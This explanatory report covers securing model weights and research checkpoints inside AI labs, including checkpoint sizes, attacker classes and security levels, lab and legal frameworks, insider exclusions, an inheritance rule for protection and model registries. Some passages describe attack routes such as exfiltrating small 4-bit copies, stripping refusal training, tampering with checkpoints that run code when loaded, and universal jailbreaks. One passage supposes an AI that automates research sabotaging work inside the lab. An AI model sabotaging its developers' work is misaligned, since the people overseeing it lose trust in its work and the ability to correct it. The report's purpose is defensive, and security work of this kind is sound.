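# Securing Research Checkpoints and Model Copies Inside AI Labs

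## What a checkpoint is and why labs hold so many copies

A large language model is stored as a set of files containing numbers, called weights. During training, a computer cluster runs trillions of words through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. Anyone with the finished files and enough computing power can run and modify the model, so companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet.

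The production weights, which serve customers, are one of a lab's many copies of a model. Research and training also produce research copies: saves from half-finished runs, variants for experiments, compressed versions, and duplicates on other clusters or on partners' machines. Securing research copies means protecting them from theft, leaks and tampering while researchers use them every day.

Weights deserve this care because a thief who takes them gets the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the policy research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief can use such a model without the data, computing power and know-how needed to rebuild it. Running it requires only suitable hardware and the model's architecture (the layout of the network), which the weights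 may reveal. RAND put the running cost in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

### What a checkpoint holds

A checkpoint is a saved state of a model during or after training. Some checkpoints hold only the weights, but one meant for resuming a run also holds the state of the optimizer, the algorithm that sets how much each weight changes at each training step. Adam, the usual choice, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients (how strongly and in which direction changing the weight would affect the model's error) and one of their squares. These averages make up most of a training checkpoint, which is why the whole file is several times larger than the weights, as *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (2026) notes.

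Labs save checkpoints often because training runs break down often. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's training of Llama 3, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or nearly eight times a day. Faults in the GPUs, the processors that do the training, caused more than half of the interruptions. After each failure the run restarts from its last save, so engineers want recent saves stored nearby. The system described in the paper, also called TierCheck, keeps small incremental saves in the memory of the training machine and the one next to it, and sends full saves to remote storage in the background. It deletes the copies in memory only once the remote copy is safe. Each processor writes its own slice, or shard, so a checkpoint from a large run consists of many files in several places. The design is meant to copy checkpoints widely and quickly, which puts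 it somewhat at odds with security.

### One model from pretraining to release

The K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi publishes its intermediate checkpoints, unlike closed labs. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents the development of six models from first step to release, the largest of which has about 379 billion parameters (weights).

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The model learned to predict the next token on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific papers. The team saved checkpoints during training and averaged the last few into one at the end. A lab therefore has reason to keep old checkpoints both to recover from a crash and to build the model for the next stage. Mid-training then used about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data in four stages, each starting from the previous stage's checkpoint.

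The team then trained five separate experts from the last mid-training checkpoint, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions. It used reinforcement learning, a method in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever succeeded. Each expert is a fine-tune, which is a model made by training an existing model further, usually for a narrower purpose. The team merged the five into a single model, which took a few minutes, and gave that model a last round of fine-tuning on demonstrations.

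Reinforcement learning creates running copies of a model as well as saved ones. The model has to generate many attempts, usually on separate machines from those that train it. *FlashNext-RL* (Yao and He, 2026) describes a run in which one machine trained the model while three others ran six serving copies, and the trainer kept sending those copies its updated weights. This modest experiment therefore had seven copies in memory at once.

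When labs release a model, they also produce compressed versions. Compression, or quantization, stores each weight in fewer bits, which lowers quality somewhat but lets the model run on cheaper hardware. The K2 Team published its flagship in 8-bit and 4-bit builds. For two of the smaller models, it also published adapters, which are small files of added weights that change a base model's behaviour and work only with that model. The K2 adapters make text generation up to 2.2 times faster.

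By the end, the flagship had 68 published checkpoints from eight logged training runs, and the six models together had 380 checkpoints and 23 compressed builds. These figures come from a project that set out to publish its history, so a closed lab may keep fewer. But they exclude the small-scale experiments that preceded each big decision and any duplicates on researchers' own storage. Even people inside a lab would find it hard to establish how many copies it holds.

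### How large each copy is

One trillion parameters is a realistic size for a worked example. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) lists two models of that size from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K2.5, and lists the parameter counts of Anthropic's models as unknown. Moonshot's later Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026).

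A checkpoint's size is its number of parameters times the bytes each one takes up. Models usually run with two bytes (16 bits) per weight, which gives 2 terabytes (TB) for a trillion parameters. For training, Han and colleagues count 14 bytes: the two-byte weight, a more precise four-byte master copy of it, and four bytes for each of the Adam optimizer's two averages.

| Copy of a one-trillion-parameter model | Bytes per parameter | Size |
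|---|---|---|
| Weights at 16 bits | 2 | 2 TB |
| Training checkpoint, everything saved | 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 | 14 TB |
| Training checkpoint without the 16-bit weights | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 | 12 TB |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.5 | 0.5 TB |
| Adapter with 500 million added weights | 2 per added weight | 1 GB |

Real files match these sums. The final weights of the K2 flagship take up 758 GB, or two bytes for each of its 379 billion parameters. The 12-byte version is also in use. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a checkpoint that leaves out the 16-bit weights, since the software can recreate them from the master copy. For 166.7 billion parameters, it takes up 1,863 GiB, or about 2 TB. The optimizer also affects checkpoint size. Yao and He used Muon, which keeps a single average for most weights and would cut nearly another 4 TB from the checkpoint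 of a trillion-parameter model.

The adapter figure is the roughest, because an adapter's size is a design choice. In the K2 flagship, which is 6,144 wide, a square grid of weights of that width holds 37.7 million numbers. The common low-rank adapter keeps those weights fixed and adds to them the product of two thin grids, one 6,144 by 16 and the other 16 by 6,144, which together hold 196,608 numbers, about half a percent of the original. Adapting more of the model or using thicker grids makes a larger file. For a trillion-parameter model, one gigabyte is a plausible total, about one two-thousandth of the base model's size.

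The 4-bit row probably matters most to a defender. RAND advises labs to assume that a thief will take 4 bits of each weight even when the lab stores more, since 4-bit versions still perform decently. So a thief would want only half a terabyte of a 14 TB training checkpoint, and that much fits on a drive the size of a matchbox.

### Which copies are dangerous

A research copy can be nearly as capable as the production model, or more capable if it comes from the next model's training run. Post-training of the K2 flagship took 13.3 days, and a checkpoint from the last day presumably differs little from the released model. Earlier checkpoints are less refined. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that capability gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training. That lowers the value of a raw pretrained checkpoint,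 but perhaps not by much for a thief with some skill. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that fine-tuning and similar methods are relatively cheap, and that small teams could use them to strengthen a base model they could never have trained themselves.

Many research copies also lack the production model's safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Some safeguards, such as filters and monitoring, run in the service around a model, so they don't carry over to any stolen copy. Others are trained into the weights, so that the model tends to refuse harmful requests. A pretrained checkpoint has not yet had this training. Labs deliberately train helpful-only models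 to follow instructions without the usual refusals so that they can measure the models' capabilities.

How much this adds to the danger depends on how hard refusals are to remove. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group on AI security called the SL5 Task Force, told a conference that whoever steals a model's weights can strip out its safety training (Thiergart (2025), in *Security*). If she is right, a helpful-only copy saves the thief a step. A state with its own machine-learning engineers would gain little from this. It matters more for a criminal group, or for the thousands of people who might download a leaked file and run it unmodified.

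Safety researchers also deliberately make models with a harmful trait, such as a tendency to deceive or a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, to test whether their detection methods find it. These models could be stolen, but a colleague could also mistake one for an ordinary checkpoint and build on it.

Protecting research copies also matters more as AI does more of the research. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) expect that as a lab approaches full automation of its research, a model's economic value will come more from internal work than from serving customers. An attacker may then most want a copy that customers never use.

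Many copies, however, are worth little to a thief. An early checkpoint from a 15-trillion-token run has been trained on only a small fraction of the data. The smallest K2 model has about one billion parameters and is meant for phones. Some runs fail, as when the K2 Team first applied its mathematics training to that small model. The variety of the model's outputs collapsed, and the team had to change the recipe. An adapter does nothing without its base model, and a single shard holds only part of a model's weights. RAND excludes from its scope any model whose weights are not critical to secure, and sees no value in guarding particular copies of a model that is already public. Still, weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, and a rival could probably learn a fair amount from a long series of checkpoints and their logs.

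### Theft, leaks and tampering

Theft is deliberate copying by someone with no right to the weights, or by an insider who abuses that right. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff to an armed break-in. One is "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data". Its examples include backups, researchers' local copies, copies meant to be temporary, and training checkpoints left over after a run, which everyone may have forgotten. RAND's cases come from outside AI. For instance, attackers got Uber's user data through backups stored outside the production systems in a less secure environment.

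Weights can also leak by accident, when somebody sets a permission wrongly or sends a file to the wrong place. In 2023 Microsoft exposed 38 TB of confidential data, including backups of employees' workstations, through an access token that granted more access than its maker intended. That is more than twice the size of the full training checkpoint in the table above. Leaked weights can spread further than stolen ones, because a thief has reason to keep them private, while anyone can copy files from the public internet. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about Meta's language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

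Unlike theft or a leak, tampering changes the lab's own copy of a checkpoint, and the flaw carries over into models built from it. In the K2 lineage, a hidden change to the last mid-training checkpoint could have reached all five experts, the merged model and the release. A tampered checkpoint can also run malicious code on the machine that opens it. PyTorch, the most widely used training software, saves by default in a format that can carry arbitrary program code, and *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* warns that loading an untrusted checkpoint can run that code. Thiergart expects the incentive for sabotage to rise steeply once rival countries are close to each other in automated AI research, and adds that slow, covert sabotage would be very hard to detect.

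RAND's 2024 report covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, not their integrity. RAND does recommend that labs at its middle security level compare their security software with a protected reference copy, and notes that the same method could protect the integrity of the wider system. Still, a lab's rating on RAND's scale is weak evidence of whether the lab would notice an edited checkpoint.

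### Attackers and security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It then defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by which class a system can likely keep out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce both scales.

| Level | Whom the system can likely stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
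| SL2 | Most professionals looking for an easy target | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money and skill but real access |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
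| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with methods years ahead of public knowledge |

RAND's scale does not cover insiders until SL3, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. That gap matters a good deal for research copies, which exist so that staff can work with them. RAND also words SL5 more weakly than the other levels, saying that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop the operations that level covers. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach.

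The levels summarise expert judgement, and RAND does not offer them as a compliance standard. Its 32 interviewees largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND leaves it to the lab to decide which level a particular research copy needs.

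RAND's central advice on handling copies, which applies from SL2, is to move all copies of the weights onto a limited number of systems that the lab monitors and that control access. RAND calls this a prerequisite for many other forms of security. Access lists, encryption and logs are tied to particular systems, so they don't protect a copy stored elsewhere. RAND warns that however good the rest of a lab's security is, a thief can still take the weights from a less secure copy. SL3 allows only a few central locations, perhaps one each for training, research and production, and researchers can no longer make extra copies on their own.

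Labs can follow this advice even though training tools like TierCheck deliberately spread saves across many machines, as long as centralising means limiting the number of systems and not the number of files. A cluster can hold thousands of shards and still be guarded as one system, but problems start when a copy leaves the cluster.

The SL5 Task Force has taken the idea furthest. It is a non-profit that began work in March 2025 and aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and its members include security engineers from frontier labs. In March 2026 it published version 0.1 of a draft standard, which concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. The draft places every system with direct access to the most sensitive weights inside weight enclaves, which are isolated parts of a network that is cut off from the outside world. Fine-tuning and interpretability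 research (the study of a model's inner workings) must happen inside the enclave, as must training and running the model, so the draft makes no exception for research copies. It applies to models that pass capability thresholds, which Thiergart and colleagues call covered models, and each lab decides which of its models these are.

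## Deciding which research models get which level of protection

No lab has to follow the SL5 draft, so a lab's current obligations to protect research copies come from its own published framework and from California and EU law. These rules mostly cover research copies, though usually by implication. Some mention unreleased weights, but none of the company frameworks sets a protection level specifically for checkpoints, adapters or helpful-only models. A lab therefore has to write its own rule for how staff should store a newly saved checkpoint.

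### What the rules in force cover

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary policy that ties the company's protections to capability thresholds, such as the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help in making biological or chemical weapons. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, whose second version dates from April 2025, is also voluntary and based on capability, while its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its third version of September 2025, recommends a RAND-style security level for each capability threshold. The levels run from about SL2 for serious help with biological or cyber attacks to SL4 for automating AI research.

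The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and the security rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it.

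| Rule | What triggers protection | When it starts and ends | Research copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, scaling policy 3.4 | Capability thresholds | No fixed start during training, no stated end | Implied |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | "High" or "Critical" capability | Before deployment at High; already during development at Critical | Distilled models named if they gain unexpectedly; others implied |
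| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | The legal definitions in California and the EU | No stated start; applies while weights are unreleased | Unreleased weights named |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Capability thresholds | When tests show a model reaching a threshold | Implied |
| AI Office, Code of Practice | Systemic-risk status under the AI Act | Whole lifecycle, until publication or secure deletion | Implied by "lifecycle" |
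| SB 53 | Training compute and company revenue | Applies while weights are unreleased | Unreleased weights named |
| SL5 draft | Capability thresholds, which each lab applies | Covers training itself | Fine-tuning and research on covered models named |

Much of the difficulty comes from rules that depend on whether a model is deployed. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and each one must describe the security measures for the models it covers. The reports cover all public models, plus any internally deployed model whose risks of misbehaviour or of automating research significantly exceed those in earlier reports. At a minimum, that includes internally deployed models doing large-scale, fully autonomous research. A checkpoint in storage can stay out of every Risk Report because it isn't deployed, even though a thief could run it.

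The older policy was clearer on this point. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set conditions under which the company "may deploy or store a model", so storage alone was enough to require protection. Version 3 replaced fixed lists of controls with arguments about outcomes. Anthropic now recommends that a developer make a strong argument that theft of its weights won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, and expects to meet that standard itself for the weapons threshold above. Such an argument can't succeed if it ignores stored copies with the same capabilities. The current policy therefore covers research copies, but no sentence in it forbids storing them with less protection to save money.

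Unreleased models can get close attention when a company uses them heavily. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, an internal model that appears more powerful than Mythos, its top model. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers Model 2 alongside Mythos 5 and has separate notes on its coverage of unreleased models.

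Lightly used variants are a harder case. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report sorts the models the company serves, internally and externally, into categories, many of which contain a large number of models that Anthropic considers low-risk because their capabilities or usage are limited. That inventory is mainly about the risk of models misbehaving, which is less of a worry when a model is lightly used. Light use is a poor reason to worry less about theft, though, because a thief can run a stolen copy as much as he likes, even if the lab rarely uses the model.

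OpenAI's governance framework has a similar split but resolves it better. Its risk assessments apply to models that the company has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", but its security measures cover more. OpenAI lists encryption, continuous monitoring, multi-party approval and detailed logging for unreleased model weights. It also counts storage among the activities that can create a risk of severe harm. However, the list of measures doesn't set different levels of protection, so a researcher can't tell from it whether a small experimental model needs the same treatment as the next flagship. It also doesn't specify which attackers the measures should stop.

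SB 53 has the broadest wording of the binding rules. A covered developer must describe how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. "Unreleased" could mean the weights of a model that customers can't yet use, or any weights the company hasn't published, but research copies normally fall under both readings. The law sets no minimum standard for this security. It holds a company to the practices it chose to publish, so a company that honestly describes and follows a weak practice would seem to satisfy this clause. Anthropic documents its SB 53 compliance separately from its scaling policy, so the policy is not the place to judge whether the company meets the law.

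Compute thresholds have two advantages for research copies. SB 53 counts the operations in the original training run together with those in later fine-tuning, so a fine-tuned version of a frontier model exceeds the threshold because the original model did. A lab also knows roughly how many operations a training run will use before the run starts. Capability thresholds are closer to what makes a model dangerous, but a lab has to test a model to find out whether it meets one.

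### The two scope rules in the EU Code

Signatories of the Code commit to adequate cybersecurity "along the entire model lifecycle". Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, that lifecycle begins at the start of the large pretraining run and includes the provider's further training of its own model. On that reading, the Code covers pretraining checkpoints and the lab's own fine-tunes without naming them.

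The first scope rule requires protection until the company makes the weights available for public download or securely deletes them. Retiring a model from service does not end this protection, which matters because people tend to forget old checkpoints. Deletion counts only once every copy is gone, and the Code's separate duty to register storage locations should help a lab confirm that.

Suppose a lab publishes its refusal-trained model but keeps a helpful-only version private. If the two count as one model under the Code, publishing the first might end the duty to protect the second. That would do little harm if the private version differs only in its refusals, since users can strip those from the public model, but more harm if it had also learned something the public model never did. The safer reading is that publication ends the duty only for the exact weights the lab published.

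The second rule exempts a model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. This makes sense for general-purpose models, because a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than one available for free. The set of exempt models grows whenever someone publishes a stronger model.

The rule, or at least the simplest reading of it, fails for a model fine-tuned in a dangerous speciality. A lab might have an ageing flagship model that public models have overtaken in every respect, so the Code no longer requires the lab to protect it. If a research team then fine-tunes it on laboratory protocols for handling viruses, in order to test a filter for biological misuse, the result would still be worse than the public models at mathematics, programming and general knowledge. But it could be better than any of them at helping someone troubleshoot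 work with a pathogen.

If "capabilities" means overall ability, this fine-tune is exempt and the lab could leave it on an ordinary file server. If an exempt model must be inferior in every capability that bears on a systemic risk, the fine-tune is covered. The second reading fits the purpose of the commitment much better, because signatories promise to keep the risks from theft acceptable, and those risks depend on specific dangerous capabilities rather than average performance. A lab that follows this reading would compare its model with public ones separately in each dangerous field and claim the exemption only if its model is inferior in all of them. It would also repeat the comparison after any further training, because a model that was exempt before the training may not be exempt afterward.

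The exemption is also limited because it compares capabilities, which only reflect what a thief would gain. If a lab builds an important model from one that is worthless to a thief, it still has reason to protect the original from tampering.

### The insiders whom ASL-3 leaves out

A level also has to specify which attackers it protects against, and for research copies the most important exclusion concerns the researchers. Anthropic grades its protections by AI Safety Level (ASL), a scale separate from RAND's. The ASL-3 security standard was meant to protect the company strongly against most attackers who try to steal weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) includes criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and internal employees among the attackers in scope. It excludes state programmes that target the company specifically and about ten non-state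 groups with comparable resources.

A footnote greatly narrows "internal employees". Until 14 May 2025, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's (2026) history of its scaling policy. On that date, version 2.2 of the policy amended the footnote to exclude both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. Later that month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

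Insiders are classed as basic or sophisticated by their access to systems that process model weights, regardless of skill. A basic insider has neither persistent nor time-limited access. A sophisticated insider has persistent access or can request time-limited access. An expert hacker who works in the company's legal department therefore counts as basic, while a junior researcher who can request an afternoon on the training cluster counts as sophisticated. Almost everybody who works directly with research copies is a sophisticated insider and so belongs to the excluded group.

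Critics objected that Anthropic had narrowed the standard just before having to meet it. They also argued that most readers would take "sophisticated insiders" to mean a few unusually capable or privileged people, and some disputed whether the term covered data-centre operators at partner companies. The second complaint seems fair on the wording alone, because a reader who saw "internal employees" on the list of attackers and skipped the footnote would have badly misunderstood the standard.

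When Anthropic made the amendment, it argued in the policy's changelog that the threats behind ASL-3 did not call for this protection. The weapons threat involves large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. It thought the few employees capable of stealing a model would not change the risk much. It saw the main threat from AI that automates research as the AI sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't require anyone to steal weights.

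The argument about jailbreaks is reasonable if an insider steals a model and keeps it, but weaker if the insider publishes it, because a single leak also gives many people an unguarded model. Anthropic aims to reinforce its filters against a new jailbreak within days to weeks, but nobody can recall leaked weights. The claim that few employees could carry out a theft may have been true in 2025, but it becomes less reassuring as a company grows and more staff can request access.

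Anthropic did not claim that its 2025 ASL-3 measures would stop these insiders, but the measures already required an employee who wanted access to weights to give a justification and get a second person's approval. Excluding them falls short of RAND's SL3, which includes insiders with genuine access to the system. A lab that meets ASL-3 has therefore not necessarily reached SL3, despite the shared number.

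The February 2026 Risk Report again puts sophisticated insiders out of scope, but for a different reason than the changelog gave. Anthropic now says that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". This reason is more candid but also more worrying, because Anthropic concedes that the protection would be worth having.

In version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections but doesn't restate who they are meant to stop. The policy does address insiders at its highest threshold, where AI can replace the company's researchers or has dramatically accelerated progress. At that stage, it recommends that even employees with maximal access, up to the chief executive, get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plans for that stage include keeping central logs of all critical development work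 and using AI to search them for concerning behaviour by insiders. For now, a lab that adopts ASL-3 as its standard for research copies needs separate protections against the people who use those copies.

### A checkpoint exists before anyone has tested it

All the capability-based rules depend on the lab knowing what a model can do, which it doesn't yet know for a new checkpoint. Training software saves the file in minutes, but a serious test of dangerous capabilities takes weeks and may involve outside experts. Until the results arrive, the lab either guesses or uses a default, which in a busy research cluster is probably whatever storage the last project used.

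Testing every checkpoint is not practical. The K2 flagship had 68 published checkpoints, and its post-training took less than two weeks. In October 2024, Anthropic decided to run comprehensive assessments after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements after training. The interval had been three months, but the company found that this led teams to test frequently at the expense of thoroughness. Within six months, a lab could turn a raw checkpoint into a nearly releasable model several times over.

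Early tests also tend to understate the danger. A pretrained checkpoint follows instructions poorly, so it may fail a test that it would pass after a little fine-tuning, which a thief could do. Even fully trained models can look weaker than they are. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step, though it thought the effect was probably small. OpenAI treats any one-time measurement as a lower bound on what a model can do. A low score is therefore weak grounds for giving a checkpoint less protection.

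Anthropic's 2025 policy had a sensible rule for uncertainty. According to the company's ASL-3 announcement, a model needed the higher level of protection if it had reached a capability threshold or if the company had not yet determined that it was sufficiently far below one. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 on that basis, with its tests still unfinished. The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants less protection. But the company activated the standard as part of the launch, and the model's checkpoints must have existed for some time by then. A rule that takes effect at launch comes too late for most research copies, even if many of the controls were in place earlier.

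Waiting for certainty is also getting harder to justify. In February 2026 Anthropic said it was increasingly difficult to confidently rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. If tests can't answer that question for a finished flagship model with a whole team studying it, they won't answer it for a checkpoint saved by one researcher.

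### Three ways to close the gap

**Protecting every copy alike** removes the decision. With only one class, nobody can misclassify a sensitive checkpoint and leave it in less protected storage. The approach also fits RAND's advice to keep all weights on a limited number of systems. But it makes research harder. A lab that required a second person's approval to open each of K2's 380 checkpoints, even those of the small model for phones, would soon have staff looking for ways around the rule. Anthropic's ASL-3 report mentions "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as continuing work, and that was for a standard with a narrower purpose. A single level also creates pressure to set it low enough for everyone to tolerate, which leaves too little protection for the few models that need more.

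**Inheritance** gives each new copy the level of the model it came from and keeps it there until somebody reviews it. Governments do much the same with classified information, where a document that draws on a secret source carries the source's marking until an authorised person removes it. The lab knows the level as soon as the file exists, without testing it, and mistakes mostly lead to too much protection. The rule depends on a reliable record of which model each copy came from, and it produces a queue of requests to lower levels. It can't set a level for a new pretraining run, which has no parent, and it sets the level too low when a child is more dangerous than its parent, as with the virology fine-tune above.

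**Forecasting** assigns a level before training starts, based on the planned compute and the results of earlier models. It works for new runs and gives a security team time to prepare. Anthropic did something like this in 2025 after releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, which fell below the ASL-3 threshold but showed some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons. It decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections before it knew whether they were necessary. Forecasts can be wrong, and they are least reliable for the small, odd experiments that make up most of a lab's copies. Compute predicts general ability fairly well, but it is almost no help in predicting whether a small fine-tune on unusual data will be dangerous.

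Inheritance looks like the best of these as a daily rule, with a forecast to supply the level at the root of each new lineage. A lab would still want a uniform minimum for everything, so that a file with a missing record doesn't drop to no protection at all. The starting level of any copy is then the highest of the following:

- the level of every model it came from, including any model whose outputs trained it,
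- the level that the lab forecast for the training run,
- the level that its training data or purpose calls for.

The last item fixes the problem in the virology case. Taking the highest level also determines how to protect merged models. The K2 Team, for example, merged five experts into one model. If one expert had been trained in a dangerous speciality, the merged model would have needed that expert's level of protection.

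Anyone with a reasonable suspicion that a model needs more protection should be able to raise its level immediately. Lowering the level should require evidence and review by someone who does not work on the project. This asymmetry will annoy people, but too much protection wastes some researcher time, while a stolen model can't be recovered.

### The inheritance rule on four copies

Suppose a hypothetical lab begins training a one-trillion-parameter model and forecasts that the model will need SL3. A lab with a more capable model might start at SL4, which is roughly what Anthropic recommends across the industry for models that could replace rare experts in developing new biological weapons.

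**The mid-training checkpoint** has no tested ancestor, so its level, SL3, comes from the forecast for the run. The lab should not lower that level just because the checkpoint performs badly as a chatbot. To review the level fairly, the lab would need to fine-tune the checkpoint with about as much effort as a competent thief would make, then test the result. This will rarely be worth doing for a late checkpoint, because the test would probably confirm SL3. If the finished model later turns out to need only SL2, that is decent evidence that its earlier checkpoints do too, though not proof, since a thief could train them in a different direction. Protection against tampering should stay strong for as long as anyone builds new models from the checkpoint, even if the lab lowers the level for theft.

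**The helpful-only fine-tune** should keep the SL3 protection it inherits from its parent. Its limited use, by a few researchers and no customers, is irrelevant to theft, although it is the usual argument for a lower level. It also makes sense not to raise the level, because a capable thief could probably strip the refusals from the parent anyway. The extra danger comes mainly from a leak, so it makes sense to give fewer people access to the fine-tune than to the parent and to delete it when the tests are over.

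**The adapter** also starts at SL3, even though it is only one gigabyte and does nothing on its own. The review can be quick, but it should establish who else has the base model. If the base is secret and the adapter only makes text generation faster, like K2's, a reviewer can reasonably drop it to SL2. If the base is public, or a partner holds a copy, the adapter may be all that an attacker still needs. An adapter that removes refusals or adds a dangerous skill should then stay at SL3 or go higher. Its small size is a reason for more care, since limits on outgoing data that would catch a two-terabyte transfer may miss one gigabyte. Once someone merges the adapter into the base, the result is a full model that inherits from both.

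**A small distilled model** can fall outside a carelessly written version of the rule. Distillation trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. No weights pass from teacher to student, so a lineage record that only tracks files would show no connection between them. The rule above counts the teacher as a parent, so even a three-billion-parameter student starts at SL3.

That is usually too high, but testing a small model takes little time or money. If public models outperform it in every dangerous field, the lab can lower its protection to SL1 or SL2, and the model would qualify for the EU exemption even on the strict reading. If a student learned mainly from the teacher's answers about pathogens or software exploits, the lab should not lower its protection until after a proper review. A small model can be surprisingly capable in the one area it was trained on, which is why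 OpenAI's Preparedness Framework singles out distilled models with unexpectedly large gains.

A lab may train dozens of such student models in a month, and reviewing each one would overwhelm the reviewers. The lab could instead approve a protection level in advance for a whole category, such as students below a certain size that learn only from general-purpose data, and test a sample to check that the level still fits.

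## Finding and registering every copy

The inheritance rule works only if a lab knows which model each copy came from and where the copy is now. A model registry is a database of this information. If someone breaks into a storage server, the security team should be able to look up within minutes which models were on it, how dangerous they are and whom to call. Without a registry, the team has to ask researchers, few of whom remember everything they saved months ago.

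### What a registry entry needs

Most research teams already use an experiment tracker, such as the open-source program MLflow. A tracker records the settings and results of each training run, and often the files the run saved, so that researchers can compare runs. Some trackers include a model registry, which lists the versions of a model and marks the one ready for release. But a tracker only records what research code sends to it. When a researcher copies a checkpoint to another cluster with an ordinary copy command, the tracker still lists only the original location.

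An entry that a security team can rely on needs at least the eight fields below. The example entry describes a compressed version of a fine-tune.

| Field | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Content hash | 9f3c41… | Recognising an exact duplicate, or a changed file |
| Parent | Save 5 of the same project | Setting the protection level; tracing a flaw to later models |
| Owner | A named researcher and a deputy | Someone to answer questions and approve deletion |
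| Purpose | Testing a misuse filter | Judging whether the lab still needs the copy |
| Protection level | SL3, inherited | Deciding where the copy may be stored |
| Storage locations | Research cluster A; one backup | Knowing what an intruder could have reached |
| Review date | 1 March 2027 | Catching copies that people have forgotten |
| Status | Active, quarantined or deleted | Separating copies that exist from those that don't |

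A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, and changing a single bit produces a different one. A large checkpoint consists of thousands of files, called shards, so one hash per file isn't enough to identify it. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends a manifest, which lists every file in the model with its hash. Hashing the manifest gives one string that identifies the whole checkpoint, and that string belongs in the registry.

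The parent field has to allow several parents, because labs merge models and train small models on the outputs of larger ones. Colleagues can also use the purpose field to avoid building on a model that a safety team deliberately trained to deceive.

### From one production model to 640 copies

Suppose a lab keeps 100 checkpoints from a pretraining run, and 40 fine-tuning projects save five checkpoints each. Storing all 300 checkpoints on two clusters makes 600 copies. If each project also stores a single copy of one compressed version, the lab has 640 copies, compared with one production model. These assumptions are modest, given that the K2 Team published 380 checkpoints.

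The registry for this lab would have 340 entries, one for each distinct set of weights, and those entries would list 640 locations. The lab could easily lose track of a copy by treating an entry as a single location. For example, if it deletes a checkpoint from one cluster and marks the whole entry "deleted", any copy stored elsewhere no longer has a valid record.

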